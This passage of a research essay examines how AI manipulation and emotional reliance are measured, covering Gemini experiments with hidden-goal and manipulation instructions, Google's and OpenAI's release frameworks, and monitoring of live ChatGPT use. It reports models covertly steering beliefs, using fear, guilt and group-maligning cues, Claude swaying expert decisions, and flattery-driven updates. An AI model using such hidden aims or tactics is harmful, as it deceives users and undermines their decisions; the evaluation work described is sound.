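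These rates are approximate. On clear examples labelled by experts, the judge found 94 per cent of the cues, and 93 per cent of its flags were correct. On harder cases, its labels matched people's only 57 per cent of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of these hard cases barely agreed with the judge, and agreed with lay raters no better than chance. Even so, such errors are unlikely to explain a more than threefold difference between two groups of conversations scored by the same judge.

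The researchers also generated conversations with simulated users, in which the cue rates were 64.5 and 22.3 per cent, more than twice as high as with real participants. They think the main reason is that real and simulated participants behave differently, although they could also prompt the model to act worse when no real person would read its replies. The simulations ranked the two instructions correctly but overstated how often real users encounter manipulation. When the researchers asked the model just to help a simulated user decide, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained a cue. The figure of 8.8 per cent therefore applies to a model that is promoting something, and is probably well above the rate in ordinary use.

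### How to read an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report most of their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who experience it divided by the number who don't. Suppose 30 of 100 people change sides after talking to a chatbot, and 20 of 100 do so after reading cards. The odds are about 0.43 (30/70) for the chatbot and 0.25 (20/80) for the cards. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.71. The ratio of the proportions, 30 per cent to 20 per cent, is 1.5. If the chatbot and the cards worked equally well, both ratios would be 1.

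The gap between the two ratios can be much larger. In the finance experiments, 316 of 644 people strengthened their belief after talking to the model when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 99 of 588 who read the cards. These proportions are 49 and 17 per cent, so the chatbot made the change 2.9 times as likely. The odds ratio is (316/328) / (99/489), or 4.76, which a reader could easily mistake for a nearly fivefold increase in likelihood.

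### Results by subject and country

The next table gives the percentage of people with each outcome. Odds ratios compared with the cards are in brackets, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** strengthened belief | 56% (1.46*) | 55% (1.39*) | 47% |
| Flipped belief | 49% (2.10*) | 46% (1.83*) | 31% |
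| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% (1.34*) | 39% (1.25*) | 34% |
| Donated some of the bonus | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) | 12% |
| **Finance:** strengthened belief | 49% (4.76*) | 42% (3.53*) | 17% |
| Flipped belief | 65% (3.44*) | 62% (3.05*) | 35% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% (1.20) | 19% (1.16) | 17% |
| Invested the bonus | 62% (1.52*) | 60% (1.38*) | 52% |
| **Health:** strengthened belief | 59% (1.04) | 50% (0.73*) | 58% |
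| Flipped belief | 55% (1.42*) | 41% (0.79) | 46% |
| Asked for an adviser | 21% (1.07) | 21% (1.05) | 20% |
| Gave up bonus for a trial supply | 11% (1.16) | 10% (1.02) | 10% |

The chatbot had its largest effects in finance. Its effects were much smaller in health, where it strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did when it was given only a hidden goal. In every subject, it affected people's behavior less than their beliefs.

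Some of these actions are also poor signs of harm. If the saver's chatbot had prompted her to see a professional adviser, her sister would have been relieved. Investing the £1 bonus could also be sensible, because a participant stood to gain £1 or lose 50p. The investment is worth the risk unless a loss is more than twice as likely as a gain.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. Participants in India were less likely to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health, yet more likely to take the actions that followed. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that assessors should test a system in the places where people will use it.

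That advice is sensible, but these comparisons only weakly support it. They combine all participants in each country, including those who only read cards, so they do not show whether Gemini influenced Indians more than Britons. Indian participants might have been more willing to ask for an adviser even without talking to a chatbot. The policies also differed, from farm subsidies in India to high-speed rail in Britain. Separate odds ratios for each country would be better evidence.

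### Whether the manipulative tactics added anything

In the policy experiments, the share of replies containing cues more than tripled when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, but none of the four outcomes changed significantly. Across all three subjects, the two versions of the chatbot differed significantly on only three of twelve outcomes: the strengthening of beliefs in finance, and both kinds of belief change in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model attempts manipulation does not reliably predict how well it succeeds, so assessors should measure the two separately.

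The tactics may still have had a small effect. The model instructed to manipulate produced at least slightly higher rates on all twelve outcomes, although the outcomes are not independent because the same people contributed to several of them. In the policy experiments, 49 per cent of people flipped their belief with this version and 46 per cent with the other. With about 500 people in each group, the true rate for this version could plausibly be anywhere from 9 percentage points higher to 3 points lower than for the other.

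*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which 233 people faced imaginary decisions with one good option and three harmful ones. One group discussed the decisions with a neutral chatbot, another with a chatbot that had a hidden aim, and a third with one that had both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics. In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 13 per cent of cases with the neutral chatbot, 42 per cent with the hidden aim alone, and 41.5 per cent with the tactics as well. A list of tactics may add little because a model with a hidden aim can find its own ways to pursue it.

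Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned a group, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. No cue they checked was significantly associated with what people did.

These are correlations, and they do not show that fear and guilt backfire. The model may have tried them more often on people who were already resisting. Suppose that 50 people are easy to persuade and 60 per cent of them change their minds, while 50 are resistant and 20 per cent change theirs. The model frightens 10 of the first group and 30 of the second, but this does not affect whether anyone changes their mind. Fear would still appear to backfire, because 12 of the 40 frightened people (30 per cent) would change their minds, compared with 28 of the other 60 (47 per cent).

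To measure a cue's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign which conversations include it. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned persuasion strategies this way in their study of political action. One strategy aroused empathy and moral outrage, and another had people imagine regretting their failure to act. Each of the eight strategies made people 16 to 24 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. An assessor could test guilt or false urgency the same way.

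### Choosing a fair comparison

How effective a chatbot appears depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the experiments, reports that the AI was least effective on health topics. That is correct relative to the cards, but the model instructed to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 59 per cent of people in health and only 49 per cent in finance. The odds ratio is much lower in health because the health cards alone strengthened the beliefs of 58 per cent of people, compared with 17 per cent for the finance cards.

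The finance cards contained analysts' views, while the health cards contained invented reviews by members of a focus group, such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" Even the comparison group in health therefore read made-up praise, which is itself a way to get people to follow the crowd. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may partly explain the differences between topics. They also suggest that Gemini's safety training made it duller on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The raw percentages also don't show which topic is riskiest, because dividing money between funds is a different task from choosing a pill.

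Another problem is that people who can ask questions may understand a fund better than people who only read about it, and so choose it for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the large effects in finance. If they are right, some of the measured effect is a benefit of conversation rather than manipulation.

Sabour and colleagues also used a chatbot for comparison. Their neutral chatbot discussed the same decision with people, so the comparison measures the effect of the hidden aim. Hackenburg and colleagues had their comparison group chat about unrelated subjects such as recycling, which measures the whole effect of a persuasive conversation, fair or unfair. To isolate manipulation, an assessor would need a comparison chatbot that openly argues for the same fund with true and relevant reasons. The version of Gemini with only a hidden goal comes closest,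 but it concealed its purpose and sometimes used the cues anyway.

Without such a comparison, efficacy includes fair persuasion. A participant who moves to the steady fund because she understands risk counts the same as one who moves because the chatbot frightened her. Akbulut and colleagues accept this, which is why they call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

Anthropic avoided the need for a comparison group by randomising the direction of Claude's influence. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 50 people with experience of causal analysis played the board of a fictional farming co-operative. They analysed data with Claude's help and made five decisions. A coin flip before each decision determined which option Claude would favour.

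People agreed with Claude 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. When they had been leaning the other way, they switched in 60 per cent of cases. Afterwards, only 15 per cent named Claude as an influence, while 77 per cent gave reasons that Claude had supplied.

This design still does not separate good reasons from bad ones, since both options may have been defensible. But a coin flip decided Claude's preference, so being right can't explain its success. The participants also knew little about farming, so real co-operative boards might defer less.

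### The limits on causing harm

The EU's ban on manipulation applies only to significant harm, which researchers cannot ethically cause just to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore studied small decisions. An ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Akbulut and colleagues argue that minor effects are worth measuring because they may indicate larger risks, and because small harms to many people can add up to a large harm to society.

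Precautions that protect participants also make the results less relevant to the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. Shen and colleagues avoided subjects such as self-harm, and warn that their data may understate manipulation when more is at stake. These studies would probably not have included the widower or the bullied fifteen-year-old.

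Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. The saver might be more careful with £20,000 of her own money than with an imaginary £1,000, but she might also be more frightened, and so easier to manipulate. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Google DeepMind is now exploring how to ethically test the manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents.

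Some researchers expect weaker effects outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues note that they paid people to engage with a chatbot, and that getting the public to pay the same attention may be difficult. Simon (2026) likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. This argument is good for political campaigns, which have to compete for attention, but weaker for companion apps and general chatbots, whose users start the conversation themselves.

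### What debriefing can undo

People cannot give fully informed consent to an experiment on hidden influence, because telling them about the influence beforehand would spoil the test. Researchers therefore explain it in a debriefing afterwards. Shen and colleagues told participants what hidden aim their chatbot had, and Sabour and colleagues told them which option had been best. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, written information and a compulsory quiz.

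Debriefing works best when the subject is fictional. Once participants learn that a fund does not exist, they have no reason to keep preferring it. But Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments concerned real proposals, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. A participant might keep her new opinion after learning that the chatbot had a hidden goal, especially if she had forgotten which arguments came from it. The corrections that Costello and colleagues gave people after promoting conspiracy theories to them worked well, but they rebutted each false claim individually.

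Debriefing also makes it harder to measure how long an effect lasts. Researchers who correct a false belief straight away can't learn whether it would have lasted a month, but waiting leaves people misled in the meantime. Shen and colleagues did not measure whether the changes lasted. Researchers could compromise by delaying the debriefing only for people whom the chatbot steered towards something true and harmless, such as the benefits of regular sleep. This would show how long such influence lasts, though harmful influence might fade at a different rate.

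### Testing conditioning and attachment over months

Conditioning depends on a pattern of rewards, and attachment usually takes weeks to form, so a single conversation is too short to test either. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the contexts they did not study.

To test for conditioning, researchers could recruit people who already want to save money and randomly divide them into three groups. A chatbot would praise the first group warmly after each transfer into savings. It would send the second group equally warm messages just as often, but at times unrelated to their transfers. The third group would get plain confirmations.

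If the first group saved more than the second, the cause would be the link between transfers and praise. Any difference between the second and third groups would come from friendliness alone. After four months, the researchers could stop the praise and see whether the extra transfers continued. To tell helpful encouragement from pressure that left people worse off, they would also need to ask everyone at the start how much they want to save, and record whether anyone later runs short of money.

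The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is a good starting point for testing attachment, partly because 89 per cent of participants completed it. A longer trial should also measure how often participants see friends and whether they have tried and failed to cut down their chatbot use, along with other aspects of their lives away from it. A planned week without the chatbot would show how much they miss it and whether they turn to other people.

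Researchers would be wrong to give people an AI companion designed to make them dependent. They could instead recruit users of an app that already responds to goodbyes with messages meant to make users feel guilty, and randomly assign half of them to a version without those messages. Nobody would be treated worse than before. However, the trial would need the company's help and would miss anyone who had already left the app because of the messages.

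An independent committee should check the results as they come in and stop the trial if one group is being harmed. The researchers would also have to plan how the trial ends, because losing the chatbot could cause grief. Participants who become attached should have time to prepare and someone to contact afterwards.

These trials would have to be large, because serious harm is likely to be uncommon. Suppose 2 per cent of people develop emotional reliance within six months of using an ordinary companion, and 3 per cent do so with one that uses guilt. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. If a fifth of participants dropped out, researchers would have to recruit about 9,500 people in total. Dropouts could also distort the result, because the most attached users are the least likely to leave.

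A developer may replace the model before a long trial ends, so these trials are most useful for features that companies keep from one model to the next, such as guilt appeals, streaks and memory.

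## From test results to a release decision, and monitoring afterwards

Developers usually decide whether to release a model within weeks, long before a six-month trial of attachment could finish. To turn a test score into a decision, a developer needs to set a limit in advance, along with a rule for what to do when a model crosses it. Google has such a limit for manipulation, while OpenAI dropped the one it had.

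### Google's manipulation level

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its limit in September 2025, in the third version of its safety framework. Version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), followed in April 2026. Google builds the Framework around critical capability levels, the levels at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm.

A model reaches Google's manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably lead to extra harm on a severe scale. Google still labels the level exploratory because research on severe manipulation is at an early stage.

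This is a very high bar, and one widower's lost sleep would fall far below it. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover only weapons, such as biological ones, and models that might undermine human control. Manipulation has no lower level, so Google leaves lesser harms from manipulation to its other safety practices.

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to catch a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. The process works roughly like this:

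1. Before a new model's first release outside the company, Google runs early warning evaluations and compares the results with the alert threshold.
2. If the model crosses the threshold, experts examine how close it is to the critical level, and Google draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if the experts think the level is still distant, Google may change the threshold instead.
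3. If the model reaches the level, Google needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal governance body has to approve it before release.

Under the Framework, a model that reaches no critical level is acceptable for release, even if it crosses an alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges. Google then gave it 13 harder, more realistic challenges, and it completed none. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level, kept its safeguards in place and released it.

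Even when a model reaches the critical level, Google may take into account what other companies' models can do. The argument is that releasing Google's model adds little risk if a rival's is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards. This is fair for a propagandist, who would use the rival's model instead. It is weaker for someone who uses whichever assistant came with her phone. And if every developer relied on this argument, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

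### How Gemini 3 Pro passed

The manipulation test for Gemini 3 Pro was similar to the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, but smaller, and had the same kinds of outcome. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people in Britain took part, of whom 421 talked to a model with manipulative instructions and 189 read cards.

On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro influenced people significantly more than the cards did. The two models did not differ significantly, and the results were well below the alert threshold. Google therefore judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level.

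Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when it was instructed to manipulate and when it was only helping a simulated user decide. This barely affected the decision, because Google designed the Framework to address harmful outcomes and relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is near the level. Google said it would keep monitoring the cues and explore further safeguards. Anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it fails would also want a limit on the cues.

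### What "no uplift" proves

One model can be more persuasive than another even if a test finds no significant difference between them. Suppose 421 people talked to each model and about half of them changed their minds. The experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 10 percentage points. If one model changed 45 per cent of minds and the next changed 50 per cent, Google would probably have reported no significant difference.

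The comparison also depends on whether the older model was safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available in the summer of 2025, before Google had a manipulation level. Showing that a new model is no worse supports the argument that releasing it adds little risk, since anyone who wants to misuse a persuasive model already has one, but it doesn't show that either model is harmless.

The alert threshold is better evidence because it stays the same when a new model comes out, unless Google decides to change it. But the Framework gives no figure for it, so outsiders cannot tell how much persuasion Google would consider too much. In the larger experiments, Gemini 3 Pro with manipulative instructions flipped far more people's views of a policy than the cards did, and many people would call that a substantial change in beliefs. Google can correctly reply that an opinion given in a paid study is not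 a high-stakes decision and that nobody came to severe harm. But the decision then depends on experts' judgement about how laboratory results would carry over to an election or a financial panic.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was one of four risks in OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated each risk medium or lower after safeguards. GPT-4o's highest rating was medium, for persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

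OpenAI's reason was that the framework covers only severe harms that meet certain criteria, and persuasion did not meet them. OpenAI uses "severe harm" to mean something like the deaths of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for models and users, including limits on political uses, and by investigating influence operations. It added that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.

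Critics told *Fortune* that this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and democracy, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion can be very dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people under authoritarian governments.

The criterion about speed matters most here, because manipulation and attachment tend to cause harm gradually. Google agrees that harm from manipulation would develop slowly and that society could defend itself, but uses this only to argue against very costly security for such models. OpenAI's criteria suit a framework for catastrophes, but the company removed the category without publishing another limit in its place on how persuasive a model may be.

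OpenAI's later tests for emotional reliance don't fill the gap left by removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, because they measure how a model behaves, not how far it can change people's minds. OpenAI's August 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 under the framework covered biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. The EU's Code of Practice has partly reversed the effect of the removal, because OpenAI signed it and signatories must assess harmful manipulation.

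Anthropic also signed the Code. Its counterpart to these frameworks is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to make commitments. Its published work has concentrated on sycophancy, users' wellbeing and the study of real conversations. This work can reveal problems but does not set a limit in advance.

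### Who checks from outside

Google gave independent groups access to an early version of Gemini 3 Pro and let them choose their own methods. One evaluation used about 75,000 prompts to test whether malicious users could get help with radicalisation, extremism or harm to democracy. The testers' classifier rarely flagged replies as overtly harmful. Google did not name the testers. Google judged that the final model's capabilities had not changed materially from the version they tested.

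That evaluation measured what the model wrote. The experiment on people mattered more to the decision, and Google's own staff ran it. An outside group would provide a much stronger check by repeating the experiment before release, with its own participants and comparison group.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, co-wrote *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which measured efficacy in the contests with debaters and canvassers. With 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, its experiments could detect much smaller effects than Google's test of 610 people. The models were already commercially available, so the results could not delay their release, but developers can use the same methods on their next models.

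The research organisation FAR.AI tests how often models try to persuade people of harmful things. In August 2025, it found that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that newer GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had become worse. Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative cues is consistent with the Gemini result, although willingness to argue for an extreme position is not the same as using unfair tactics.

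Outsiders can test a released chatbot without its developer's permission, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. But only the company can randomly assign real users to different versions of a product, see how they behave over months, or find out which version each person was using.

### What a release test cannot see

An experiment with a few hundred people is likely to miss the most vulnerable users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A random sample of 610 users would contain about one such person on average, and would have a 40 per cent chance of containing none. Researchers can recruit vulnerable people deliberately, but then have to protect them from the harm being measured.

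Release tests are also too short to show slow effects. Kalla (2026) tested one such effect directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

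Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 64th. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues that the strong effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models.

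This is good evidence against the popular fear that a chatbot could quietly change a country's politics through passing remarks. It is less reassuring for the saver, because she raises the subject of the fund herself every week and wants to be told what to do. The experiment also measured political opinions, so it doesn't show how attachment develops over two months.

A company can also change a product after testing it. Under Google's Framework, a later version of a model needs another full assessment only if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the case for releasing it. Google judges this partly from general benchmarks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, describes an assessment of that model for harmful manipulation, which included outside testing. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another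 model in the family. The rule allows Google to rely on the earlier assessment if two such models share most of their original training and perform similarly.

That is sensible for biological weapons, where the danger comes from what a model knows and can do. Manipulation and attachment also depend on how the model behaves. A longer memory, a flirtatious persona or an instruction to sound hurt at goodbyes could make an AI companion more harmful without changing any benchmark score. Kirk and colleagues made people sadder at parting just by making the same model warmer.

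Companies that build products on another developer's model write their own instructions for it, so the developer may never have tested the persona that users talk to. Their products also lack any safeguards that the developer built only into its own app. It would be better to require a new test of emotional reliance whenever a company changes a product's memory, persona or standing instructions, even if the underlying model stays the same.

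### Estimating harm in real use

Since tests miss these things, developers also monitor real conversations. OpenAI worked with clinicians to write detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, then used automated systems to look for them in ChatGPT's traffic. For emotional reliance, the signs include an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Its estimates in October 2025 were:

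| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes less direct signs. If the rate of heightened attachment were the same among today's 1.2 billion weekly users, 1.8 million people would show signs of it.

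OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, because small errors have a large effect on estimates of something rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million users are heavily attached. A classifier that detects 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag 800 attached users and 999 who are not. The measured rate would be 0.18 per cent when the true rate is 0.1 per cent, and more than half of those flagged would be false alarms.

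The correction used for model judges would help only if the company knew the false alarm rate precisely, which would require checking a very large number of harmless users. Even if clinicians reviewed 10,000 of them and found ten false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be half the observed 0.1 per cent or nearly twice it. The corrected estimate of attachment would then range from zero to about 0.17 per cent. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the people the company most wants to find.

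Experts also disagree about what a good reply looks like. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. This may be one reason OpenAI's measures of its October 2025 update differ so much. OpenAI estimates that the update cut bad replies involving emotional reliance by about 80 per cent in real traffic. On its automated test, the cut was 94 per cent. Clinicians found 42 per cent fewer bad replies, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the previous GPT-5. All three measures show an improvement, but if a company published only one, its choice could greatly change how large the improvement appeared.

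Anthropic's 2026 study of conversations with Claude found that severe risks were rare but that the overall potential for harm rose over the period studied. The researchers could not establish why. The study counted conversations, while OpenAI's main estimate counts people, so their rates are not comparable. Anthropic's figures would be the same whether one person had a hundred troubling conversations or a hundred people had one each.

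Privacy limits what either company can learn. Anthropic had a model analyse the conversations so that researchers could work with totals and summaries instead of reading people's chats. This protects users but makes it harder to check a doubtful label or find out what happened to a user afterwards. Conversations also don't show what a user has given up for a chatbot unless the user mentions it. And a developer can't monitor an open model that someone runs on their own computer.

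A company could solve part of this problem by asking a random sample of users for permission to compare their conversations with regular surveys about sleep, money and time with friends. People with something to hide might refuse, so the results would still be imperfect. But they would show whether the conversations a classifier flags are associated with harm.

### When live use and tests disagree

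Monitoring results can also contradict those of tests run before release, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 3.3 per cent for the previous model to 9.9 per cent, a statistically significant increase. But when OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

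Both results could be correct. Conversations as hard as the simulated ones may be so rare in real use that a model can get much worse at them without changing the overall rate.

The live experiment may also have been too small to detect an increase. Suppose each model answered 10 million messages, and 0.05 per cent of them, or 5,000, showed signs of suicidal thoughts. If the old model answered 1 per cent of those badly, it would have given about 50 bad replies. A rise to 65 could easily be due to chance, so OpenAI might miss a 30 per cent increase. It would almost certainly notice a tripling to 150.

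The decision partly resembles the one to release the GPT-4o update in April 2025, when OpenAI gave favourable user results more weight than its testers' doubts. This time, however, OpenAI counted bad replies instead of thumbs-up ratings, which flattery can inflate. If OpenAI published the number of self-harm conversations in the live experiment, outsiders could work out how large an increase it might have missed.
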